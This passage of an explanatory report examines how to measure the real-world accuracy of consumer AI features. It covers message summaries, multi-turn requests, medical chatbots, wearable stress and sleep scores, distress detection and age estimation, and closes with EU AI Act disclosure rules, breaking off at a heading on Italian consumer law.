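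An ordinary fact-check would have missed many of the failures. Depending on topic and difficulty, 30% to 64% of GPT-4o's failed lists contained no factual error, as did 84% to 98% of Llama 3 8B's. Hao and colleagues conclude that fact-checking catches fewer failures as models grow, but these figures, as they define them, suggest that it catches a larger share.

People also graded 1,000 answers. The constraint method came much closer to their scores than asking a model for a mark out of ten did, with a mean squared error of 0.50 against 4.72. However, the human graders worked from the same kind of constraint list, so the close match shows that a model can apply such a list, but not that the list captures what a user wanted. For example, the bank customer's request contained no constraint about credit cards, so the chatbot would have scored 10.

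This test used models from 2024, so its rates are out of date, but the method still works for any feature that takes detailed requests. Users of the invented phone assistant never request a summary, so its developer would have to write standing constraints, such as "mention anything that someone asks the user to do today".

### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often explain what they want over several messages. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark that splits a complete instruction into pieces, which a simulated user reveals one at a time. It covers four kinds of task with clearly right or wrong answers, including coding and math, each run five times.

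| Model | Whole instruction at once | In pieces | In pieces, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

(Liu and colleagues give 92.7% for GPT-5.2 with the whole instruction, but its four task scores average 91.1%.)

When a request is incomplete, a model tends to guess what a typical user would want and answer immediately. It may then treat the next message as agreement with its guess. For example, someone who asks for a dinner recipe might get a beef stew. If they add that there will be six guests, the model might increase the quantities, and if they then mention that two are vegetarian, it might keep the stew and suggest serving the beef on the side.

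For the last column of the table, a separate step rewrote the whole conversation as one complete request before the model answered, which recovered about 60% of the loss. Forgetting seems to be a minor cause of the loss, because a memory tool that stored facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%.

Liu and colleagues argue that larger models can't solve the problem because the conversation lacks the information they need. Their own experiment suggests otherwise, since the simulated user has revealed every piece by the last turn, and rewriting could hardly have recovered missing details. A model trained to reread the conversation before answering might do as well as rewriting does.

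The simulated users also didn't object when the model guessed wrong. Many real people would, so the drop could be smaller in practice. Still, a developer that has tested a chatbot only with complete, single-message requests has no basis for publishing the result as the chatbot's success rate in conversation. *MedMT-Bench* (2026), a test built from long medical conversations, was also hard for models from 2025. GPT-5 scored about 60% on its high reasoning setting.

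### Asking before answering

The bank's chatbot could have avoided the overdraft by asking when and how to pay. In November 2026, Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether models ask such questions and whether the answers help. They used planning puzzles in which a person has two to six goals and a robot knows only some of them. The person also has mistaken beliefs about the starting position. The model receives both versions of the situation and the plan the person expects the robot to follow, and must list all the person's goals. An answer is correct only if it lists every goal and no others.

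None of the models asked a question on its own. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the prompts asked them directly for the goals. The researchers then told three models to ask questions first, and had a fourth, a version of DeepSeek-R1, play the person and answer them.

The effect of asking questions varied widely. On Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, asking raised Gemma-4-26B's share of correct answers from 13% to 42%. On Rovers, a puzzle about planetary exploration, Qwen3.5-27B's share fell from 52% to 37%. This was partly because the stand-in for the person sometimes gave false or confusing replies. The models also more often added goals that the person didn't have. Qwen did so in 36% of its answers after asking questions, up from 11%. The stand-in often listed all the goals, which should have made the task easy, yet no model got more than 47% of any puzzle type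 right after asking.

A developer therefore has to judge clarifying questions by comparing results with and without them, not by counting them. The test also has to withhold some important information unless the model asks for it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that a scripted patient reveals the decisive symptoms on schedule, whether or not the model asks. For two of the cases, vomiting and calf pain, the researchers added a simulated patient that only answered the model's questions.

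Questions also take up the user's time. The phone assistant can't ask one before every summary, but during setup it could ask whose messages the user never wants to miss.

### Giving the model to people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues used 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom instead of simulated users. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, including one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They all agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

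The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, until every group had produced 600 responses. For each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

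| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group compared with people using the models | 1.76 times the odds | No significant difference |

The abstract describes people who used the models as "no better than the control group", but they were significantly worse at naming conditions. Given the 34.5% ceiling, the odds put the control group below 48%. The control group was also more likely to name the most serious conditions, which the doctors had marked as red flags.

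The scoring probably inflates the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% somewhat. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to match, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But this doesn't explain why people with a chatbot did worse than people with a search engine.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below their score with the full scenario. Participants then left about half of those correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Participants were right about 39% of the conditions they listed, so they could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones.

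Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant added more symptoms later. One participant, whose scenario was gallstones, didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. One recommended a partial US phone number and Australia's emergency line in the same conversation.

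Two participants described the same bleed on the brain to GPT-4o in similar words. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign, but Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency. A doctor would have asked the first participant how suddenly the headache started.

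### Why simulated users missed the problem

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, much better than the real participants. They also varied too little, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to real people's scores on the same scenarios, and their scores for choosing a course of action were only weakly related.

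A likely reason is that simulated patients report their symptoms in an orderly way and take the advice they get. People working from the same description left out symptoms, asked leading questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" and ignored good suggestions. The finding also makes the figures from Liu and colleagues and from Sikes and Sreedharan less reliable, since both relied on simulated users.

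Scores on exam questions were no better at predicting how well people did when using a model. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about the relevant conditions, but fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly.

This is strong evidence that testing a model alone can give a badly misleading picture of a consumer product. It is weaker evidence about today's chatbots, because the participants weren't ill and they used the models between August and October 2024. Newer models know more medicine, but lack of knowledge was a small part of the problem, since the 2024 models could name a relevant condition in nearly every case. To help people more, a newer model would have to draw out the symptoms people leave out and make the best suggestion hard to overlook. Current models may well do this better, but a developer would have to test them with people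 to find out.

### Studies that found a benefit

Users with medical training can benefit a great deal. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a model named the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. For one rare disease, the rates were 85.3% and zero. Medical students know which findings to report and can recognize a plausible diagnosis, both of which the public had trouble doing.

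In a study of Google's medical chatbot, 98 patients of a Boston clinic talked to it up to five days before an appointment, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. The chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the supervising doctors never had to end a conversation under the safety rules set beforehand, but corrected or supplemented up to six conversations. Google's parent company funded the study. There was no comparison group, so the study can't show whether patients fared better than they would have without the chatbot.

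Dedicated symptom checkers may also help. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarizes research by Cotte and colleagues, who found that one such tool reduced patients' uncertainty and helped them choose a suitable level of care. None of these studies repeats Bean and colleagues' comparison using a current general-purpose chatbot and untrained users, so they don't overturn its result.

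### Asking the assistant's users

The phone assistant's developer needs to run its own test with users. In this invented study, it recruits 200 users and takes from each one recent summary in which graders found no false statement. Each user rereads the original messages and says whether the summary omitted something they needed. Thirty say yes, so the intent mismatch rate is 15%, with a Wilson interval of 10.7% to 20.6%.

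In the September test, 40 of 1,000 summaries had a material error. If 15% of the other 960 left out something the user needed, that would add 144 failures. The claim that 96% of summaries are free of material errors would still be true, but 184 of the 1,000, or 18.4%, would have failed the user in one way or the other.

The 15% depends on users' judgment in hindsight. Someone who missed a call from school will feel that the summary should have mentioned it, even if nobody could have known that morning. The developer can reduce this bias by asking some users at the start of the day what they are waiting to hear about. It should also record what each of the 30 summaries left out and have a grader judge whether a summary of a line or two could have included it, because some users may want more than a summary of that length can hold.

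The developer could also run a test with a control group, as Bean and colleagues did. It could randomly give half the volunteers AI summaries and the other half the first line of each message, as phones have long shown, then compare how quickly the two groups respond to messages that ask them to do something. If the group with summaries responds more slowly, the feature is doing harm even if the summaries are accurate.

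### Signals from live use

A developer can't run a study with 200 people after every update. Live use provides cheaper signals, but all of them are ambiguous:

| Signal | Why it may not mean failure | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The user rephrases a request | They changed their mind or want more detail | They accept a wrong or incomplete answer |
| The user abandons the session | They already have what they need | They finish the session with the wrong idea |
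| The user gives a low rating | They dislike the tone, or an unwelcome truth | They don't know that anything is missing |

Liu and colleagues assume that people usually rephrase after a bad answer, and that the final, successful wording is the best record of what they meant. That makes sense for coding, where users can see that a program doesn't run. But a person who has accepted a wrong diagnosis has little reason to ask again.

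Usage data can easily omit abandoned sessions altogether. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyzes 116,890 encounters with Symptomate, a public symptom checker, between January and August 2025. The logs record the number of questions, the session length and what users said they would do next. For the chatbot version, they also record users' sentiment at the start and end. But the analysis covers only completed encounters, so it leaves out everyone who quit before finishing.

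Ratings can even be higher among people who did worse. After Bean and colleagues' experiment, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend such models for medical purposes, despite being worse at naming relevant conditions. A company that published satisfaction scores could have presented this as a success. Research on health chatbots often has the same weakness. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, found that the evidence on using them to assess symptoms came largely from what people said they intended to do, with little observation of what they did.

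For the phone assistant, the closest equivalent to a rephrased request is a user opening the conversation right after reading its summary. The summary might have been too vague, or it might have correctly shown that the messages were worth reading. This signal misses the worst failures. If a parent reads only "Family shares holiday photos" and puts the phone away while their daughter is waiting for a lift, they look the same as a satisfied user.

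The developer can estimate how reliable a signal is by comparing it with the 200 users' answers, as it did when it checked the AI grader against human graders. With only 30 mismatches to detect, its estimate of the signal's sensitivity will be too rough to use for a published rate. A sudden rise in the signal after an update would still be a good reason to repeat the user study.

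## Checking what a product infers about its user

No message can show whether the hypothetical assistant's stress flag is right, so the developer needs a reference standard, an independent measure of the user's condition to treat as the truth. The same flag can look reliable against one reference standard and useless against another.

Products infer a user's state from a signal in several steps. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* describes these steps for the Garmin Vivosmart 4, a wristband that measures the pulse with light. An algorithm uses small variations in the time between heartbeats to estimate the balance between the branch of the nervous system that prepares the body for action and the branch that calms it. It produces a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes. It gives no score during exercise because, as Garmin's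 *Stress Tracking* explains, public speaking and running upstairs can both raise the heart rate, but for different reasons.

The sensor can measure the pulse incorrectly, and the algorithm can wrongly estimate the state of the nervous system. Even if both are right, a fast pulse in someone sitting still could come from fear, excitement or the start of a cold.

### Choosing the reference

| Inferred state | Usual reference | Main weakness |
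|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Laboratory recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity | Often a single night in a strange bed |
| Felt stress or mood | The user's own answers, several times a day | People skip questions and understand the words differently |
| Mental illness or suicide risk | An interview with a clinician | Clinicians disagree, and few users would agree to one |
| Age | An identity document | People willing to show one may be unusual |

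If an assistant flags evenings when its user seems stressed, its developer should check its accuracy by asking the user whether they are stressed. The developer has to ask on randomly chosen evenings, to catch stressful ones the assistant doesn't flag, and before any flag appears, since seeing a flag could influence the user's answer.

Developers commonly test emotion recognition from faces and voices, on which EU law places specific duties, against a weaker reference, using acted expressions or recordings labeled by strangers. A system can match the strangers' labels nearly every time and still be wrong about feelings, because someone who smiles through a miserable meeting looks happy to the labelers too. Such a test can support a claim about how a face looks, but a claim about what the person feels needs that person's own reports, collected in everyday life.

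### Why "90% accurate" misleads

In the invented test of 1,000 evenings, the stress flag had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, but only 80 of its 170 flags were right. This share, the positive predictive value, depends on the base rate *b*, here the share of evenings that are stressful:

positive predictive value = *b* × sensitivity / ( *b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × (1 − specificity) )

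With the assistant's figures, that is 0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.08 / 0.17, or 47%. The next table keeps the sensitivity and specificity fixed and changes only how often people are stressed:

| Base rate | Correct flags per 1,000 evenings | False flags per 1,000 evenings | Flags that are right | Evenings judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 90% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 89% |
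| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% | 87% |

The developer could defend "90% accurate" by pointing to the specificity, or to the 89% of evenings that the assistant judged correctly. Users can't learn from either figure how far to trust a flag. An assistant that never flagged anything would have judged 90% of the evenings correctly, slightly more than this one did. As stress gets rarer, overall accuracy rises slightly while the flags become nearly useless.

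A fair statement would be: "In a test on 1,000 evenings, the assistant flagged 80 of the 100 that users called stressful and 90 of the 900 they called calm. About half of its flags were right. If you are rarely stressed, most of your flags will be wrong." The documentation should add the version, the dates and the Wilson intervals. If the evenings are independent, the intervals are 71% to 87% for sensitivity, 88% to 92% for specificity and 40% to 55% for the share of flags that are right.

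### Stress scores and felt stress

*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) compared Garmin's stress score with students' own ratings of their stress. Students in the Netherlands wore a Vivosmart 4 for 85 days and rated the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7 four times a day. The main analysis covered 730 students and matched each rating with the average Garmin score in the half hour around it.

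When a student's answer rose by one point, the watch's score rose by an average of 0.49 points out of 100. Going from no stress to the top of the scale would therefore raise the score by about three points. Time of day mattered far more, since scores were about 23 points higher in the evening than in the morning. A feature that judges stress every evening, like the invented assistant's, could easily report this evening rise as stress.

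The students answered carefully enough for their sleep ratings to show some agreement with the watch. When they rated a night's sleep one point better than usual, the watch recorded about 20 minutes more sleep. The standardized association was 0.26, ten times as strong as the one for stress (0.026).

The study measured association, not sensitivity or specificity, so it doesn't give an error rate for Garmin's score. The students' stress was also low, averaging 2.4 out of 7, which left little variation to detect. But Siepe and colleagues tried 15 ways of matching scores to answers, with different time windows, and the association was tiny in all of them.

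*Are you stressed or just excited?* followed 95 students for 28 days and found that Garmin's stress score was associated with moderate and intense positive emotions but not with negative ones. It concludes that the name "Stress Score" is incorrect and misleads consumers. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, by Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues, also tested Garmin's score against self-reports. In that study, according to the review *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, heart rate had the strongest association with reported stress and the score had only marginal predictive value.

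Makers reply that their devices measure the body. Google tells buyers of the Pixel Watch 4 that its algorithm detects physical signs of positive and negative stress, including excitement. Google's *How Fitbit can help you measure stress* likewise describes "body responses" as moments of physical stress or excitement. TechRadar's *I'm a smartwatch expert* defends Garmin on the same grounds, arguing that heart rate and temperature sensors can't read a mood.

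This is a good answer to the charge that the sensors don't work, but it also means that a maker should test its score against a laboratory measure of arousal and describe it as arousal. Garmin's manual page *Heart Rate Variability and Stress Level* lists training, sleep and nutrition among the influences on the score, but also says that knowing the level "can help you identify stressful moments throughout your day". Most people would take that as a claim about how they feel. The makers' defense doesn't apply to the invented assistant, because it offers to silence notifications on the assumption that its user feels stressed.

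Much higher figures come from staged experiments. *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring*, a 2025 review, lists a study in which 30 students solved Sudoku puzzles in noisy, monitored and comforting settings, and models classified their stress with 95% to 99% accuracy. Each student rated their stress only once per setting, so a model that had learned only to tell the three settings apart could have scored almost as well. People at home aren't in these staged settings, so a developer shouldn't quote such a figure for a feature used there.

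### Sleep trackers

Trackers' sleep estimates can be checked against laboratory recordings, a much firmer reference, and they do much better. *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine*, a December 2025 review, reports tests of the third-generation Oura ring against such recordings, covering 421,045 short stretches of the night. The ring correctly identified about 94% of sleep but only 73% to 75% of waking time. It identified the correct sleep stage 53% of the time.

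Even so, a tracker can get the night's total nearly right, because its two kinds of error partly cancel out. Suppose someone spends eight hours in bed and sleeps for seven. With a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 74%, the tracker misses 25 minutes of sleep and counts 16 minutes of lying awake as sleep, so its total is only about 10 minutes short. If the same person sleeps for five hours and lies awake for three, the tracker misses 18 minutes of sleep but adds 47, so its total is about half an hour too high. The tracker therefore overstates sleep most for people who lie awake longest, who are also the most worried about their sleep.

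*A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* describes a 2023 test of 11 devices with 75 participants. The test found that wearables generally mistake lying still for sleep. After correcting for chance, agreement with the laboratory on sleep stages was moderate for the Google, Samsung and Fitbit watches and only fair for the Apple Watch 8 and the Oura ring.

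Few customers have evidence of how accurate a product is for people like them. Earlier studies had rarely used real clinical settings, so *Validity and clinical utility of a wrist-worn device against polysomnography* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested a Huawei watch on people referred to a sleep clinic. *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* notes that one laboratory test of the Vivosmart 4 had 18 participants, and that makers keep their algorithms opaque. Since the US Food and Drug Administration doesn't review low-risk wellness products, buyers depend on what makers and outside researchers choose to publish.

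### Distress in conversations

A chatbot company can publish three different rates about users in distress: how common the condition is, how often the product detects it, and how often the response is suitable. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures for the first and third:

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share detected | Suitable responses in hard tests, previous GPT-5 | Suitable responses in hard tests, updated GPT-5 |
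|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Not given | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Not given | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | Not given | 50% | 97% |

In a footnote, OpenAI explains that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. It adds that when a condition is rare, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI gives no figures for its own system. If a detector had a sensitivity and a specificity of 99%, and 1,500 of a million weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning, it would flag 1,485 of them and 9,985 other people, so only 13% of its flags would be right.

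False positives also make the prevalence figures uncertain. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, false alarms would account for two-thirds of a 0.15% estimate. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can significantly affect these numbers, but it doesn't say how it corrected for them.

The response rates come from more than 1,000 conversations per category, which OpenAI chose because models were likely to fail them. OpenAI rightly warns that the rates don't represent ordinary use. An automated grader applied OpenAI's own rules, so the 91% figure measures agreement with those rules. Clinicians who compared responses found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the newer model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

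OpenAI's newer figures are harder to interpret. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%", but gives neither the starting rate nor the final one. If that is a relative gain, the rate could have gone from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also tested for harm to ordinary chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the new safety context.

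*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, measures how well models recognize a crisis separately from how well they respond. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide or self-harm and listed what a good reply should do. Three AI graders, whose judgments the researchers had compared with clinicians', then scored 25 models. With criteria weighted by importance, the median score was 82.5% for recognizing the crisis and 70.3% for directing the person to help.

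Even when a model met every recognition criterion, it missed at least one step toward help in 35.3% of conversations. Most of these failures were partial. In a sample of 200, 5.5% offered no route to human help, while the other 94.5% offered some route but fell short mainly because their guidance was incomplete or generic.

*DistressBench* can't measure false flags, because every conversation in it involves suicide or self-harm. A model that treated any bad mood as a crisis would lose little on recognition. The clinician judgments used as the reference are also least reliable for recognition, where clinicians agreed with one another 75.1% of the time, the lowest rate of the seven areas graded. One model's filter shows why developers should check for both false flags and missed crises. It returned an empty reply in 34.2% of conversations with an escalating pattern but in only 0.8% of those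 about planning suicide, so it mostly blocked replies to agitated people.

A missed case can be fatal. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died after confiding her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. In May 2026, OpenAI began letting adults name a trusted contact in advance. According to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), if automated monitoring detects a serious risk, trained staff review the conversation and decide whether to notify that person.

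Human review should remove many false flags, which would otherwise lead OpenAI to wrongly tell a friend or relative that the user may be suicidal. It can't catch cases that the monitoring misses, because reviewers never see them. The feature also doesn't help anyone who hasn't set it up, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) notes that setting it up may be hard for a person in crisis. OpenAI concedes that a notification may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing. It could quantify this by publishing how many automated flags its reviewers reject.

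### Estimating age

Of the things a product infers about its user, age has the clearest correct answer, but a developer can still check its estimates against ages collected from the wrong people. ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and adds protections if it does. The Wall Street Journal reported that the feature classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. If that figure is right, the feature's sensitivity to minors was about 88%, and roughly one in eight minors could have reached the erotic content that OpenAI planned to allow adults.

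The 12% doesn't measure how often the feature mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version, some of whom had to submit a selfie video or an official ID to get out. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that a prediction can change, so even a long-standing user's account can move from the adult version to the teen version. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the feature's rollout to consumer plans.

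Suppose that 10% of users are minors and that the feature wrongly flags 5% of adults. Among 1,000 users, it would flag 88 of the 100 minors and 45 of the 900 adults, so about a third of flagged users would be adults. OpenAI can't find the true figures by counting appeals, because wrongly flagged adults have a reason to appeal but a 15-year-old with an adult account doesn't. OpenAI would have to verify the ages of a random sample of users, including people it had classed as adults.

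### Differences between users, and where to set the threshold

A product's flags can be right much more often for one group than for another, even if it detects the condition equally well in both. If one group is stressed on 30% of evenings and the other on 2%, the invented assistant's flags will be right 77% of the time for the first and 14% for the second. A developer should publish sensitivity and specificity for each group as well as the share of flags that are right. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a group gets more wrong flags because the sensor works worse for that group or because the condition is rarer in it.

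A study can find no difference between groups because its sample or criteria were too narrow to reveal one. Siepe and colleagues found that the link between Garmin's score and how stressed students felt didn't vary significantly with age, gender or depression. But the students were 22.5 years old on average, about 80% were women, and the study had excluded people with moderate or severe depression. The link was also so weak overall that it had little room to vary between groups. Rein and colleagues found almost identical scores for conversations with minors and adults, but they note that their criteria for minors didn't cover the specific resources minors need.

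Developers can move the threshold for showing a flag to get fewer false flags but more missed cases, or the reverse. Suppose a stricter setting made the assistant flag 60 of the 100 stressful evenings and only 18 of the 900 calm ones. Then 77% of its flags would be right, but it would miss 40 stressful evenings instead of 20. That would be a terrible trade when flagging suicide risk, but it is probably a good one for the assistant, because a missed evening changes nothing on the phone, while a user who trusts a false flag and silences notifications could miss their daughter's request for a lift.

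## Which laws require disclosure

In the developer's invented tests of the assistant, 4% of summaries had a material error, 15% of summaries without a false statement left out something the user needed, and 53% of stress flags were wrong. The European Union's AI Act may require the developer to declare the stress flag's accuracy, but not before December 2027. It doesn't require disclosure of the other two figures.

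The law may require a company to tell people that they are dealing with AI, to warn them that it can be wrong, or to publish how often it is wrong. Meeting one of these requirements doesn't satisfy the others. For example, a company that labels a text "Summarized by AI" hasn't warned users that the summary may be wrong or disclosed how often its summaries are. Legislators have mostly required companies only to disclose that they use AI.

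### Accuracy figures for high-risk systems

The AI Act requires accuracy figures only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15, in the European Commission's online text, requires these systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no minimum. Their instructions for use must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to state in the instructions the accuracy that it has tested and that "can be expected", along with any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people.

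The developer could meet these requirements for the stress flag with results it already has. It would declare that the feature flagged 80 of 100 stressful evenings and 90 of 900 calm ones, and that exercise can trigger false flags. The words "can be expected" should also bar a provider from declaring only a laboratory score it doesn't expect to hold in people's homes.

Providers choose their own metrics, so they can choose flattering ones. The developer might declare that the feature judges 89% of evenings correctly and omit that about half of its flags are wrong. That omission would be hard to reconcile with Article 13, which requires complete, correct and clear information. Under Recital 74, providers should also avoid misleading statements, although recitals explain a law and don't create duties.

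Even these figures may not reach users, because the instructions that Article 13 requires are for "deployers". The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines deployers as people or organizations that use an AI system under their authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who wears a watch for personal use is therefore not a deployer, and Article 13 does not require the developer to show accuracy figures on the phone. A determined user might still find them, since Annex VIII of the Act requires most providers of listed high-risk systems to file their instructions in a largely public EU database.

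### Which features are high-risk

Most consumer chatbots aren't high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses in eight areas, such as education, employment and credit, and general conversation isn't among them. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive and what counts is the purpose the provider intends. A chatbot for recipes and travel plans falls outside it, but a tool built on the same model and sold to schools for grading exams falls inside. The provider can't escape the classification just by adding a human reviewer. (A second route to high-risk status, through Annex I, covers AI in regulated products, including some medical devices.)

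Emotion recognition is on the list, under biometrics. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the Act bans it in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety purposes, and classes the uses it doesn't ban as high-risk. The draft guidelines apply this to smartwatch AI that detects feelings while tracking data such as heart rate, according to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, so the invented assistant's stress flag is probably high-risk. An employer that used the flag to monitor its staff's feelings would probably be breaking the law.

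Stress may not count as an emotion under the Act. Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and the law firm Hogan Lovells advises care in deciding whether an inferred state counts. Makers who say their stress scores measure bodily arousal could argue that their products don't recognize emotions. The assistant's developer would struggle to make that argument, because its feature responds to felt stress. A maker also can't rely on careful wording in its manual if its advertising promises insight into feelings, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by its promotional material.

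The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and estimating someone's condition each night from their personal data is probably profiling.

Message summaries would stay outside the high-risk rules even though they come in the same app. The draft guidelines treat components that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, but exclude those that are genuinely separable. Using the summaries as evidence of stress would weaken the developer's case that the two features are separate.

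On Hogan Lovells' reading of the guidelines, age estimates based on keystrokes or facial features also fall outside. A company that estimates age this way wouldn't have to disclose how many minors it mistakes for adults.

### What Article 50 requires

For most consumer chatbots, the relevant part of the Act is Article 50, which applies to many systems whether or not they are high-risk. Its first paragraph requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. According to *EU AI Act Update*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood's summary of the final guidelines on the article, a badge near the input field can meet this requirement, but a line in the terms and conditions can't. Compliance with this paragraph doesn't depend on how often the chatbot is wrong.

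The assistant's summaries may not even need this notice, because the European Commission limits the duty to systems designed for a genuine two-way exchange, and the summaries are one-way. Article 50(2) requires a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, with some exceptions. The mark would help software identify a summary as AI-generated, but wouldn't help anyone judge whether it was right.

The stress flag probably does need a notice. The third paragraph requires deployers of emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating, no later than their first exposure. Stephenson Harwood gives a wearable that infers mood as an example. For a game, it lists a pop-up during setup as one acceptable form of notice. Since the person wearing the watch isn't a deployer, the duty presumably falls on the company that runs the feature.

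The European Commission says that this notice need not explain the system's purpose, and Article 50 doesn't require it to state the system's accuracy. A notice as short as "This app uses emotion recognition" would probably be enough, although users would learn more from "About half of these flags are wrong". Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

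### Dates and technical standards

The accuracy duties were due to apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed those duties to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by Annex I, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Omnibus didn't reword Articles 13 and 15.

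Article 50 started to apply on 2 August 2026, though generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. So from August 2026 to December 2027, the assistant's developer may have to tell users that the assistant estimates their stress without having to declare how often those estimates are wrong.

A high-risk system already on the market by December 2027 stays exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for use by public authorities. A company could therefore launch a stress feature in November 2027 and postpone the accuracy declaration for years. Consumer AI changes often, but the Omnibus doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change.

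The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay partly to late technical standards. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to draft standards on accuracy and other subjects, as its *General FAQ* explains. Companies that follow an officially recognized standard are legally presumed to comply. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that drafts could skip the formal vote if national members and stakeholders responded well to them.

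They have since published a standard for quality management, but not one for accuracy. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July 2026, lists international standards for evaluating language systems and classifiers as still under development. Those standards are the most relevant to the assistant's summaries and stress flag. The subject of one European draft is also unclear. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025) describes it as covering accuracy and robustness, but the Luxembourg sheet lists the same number under the title "Transparency". For now, developers have to choose their own methods and be ready to defend them.

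### Warnings under Italian consumer law

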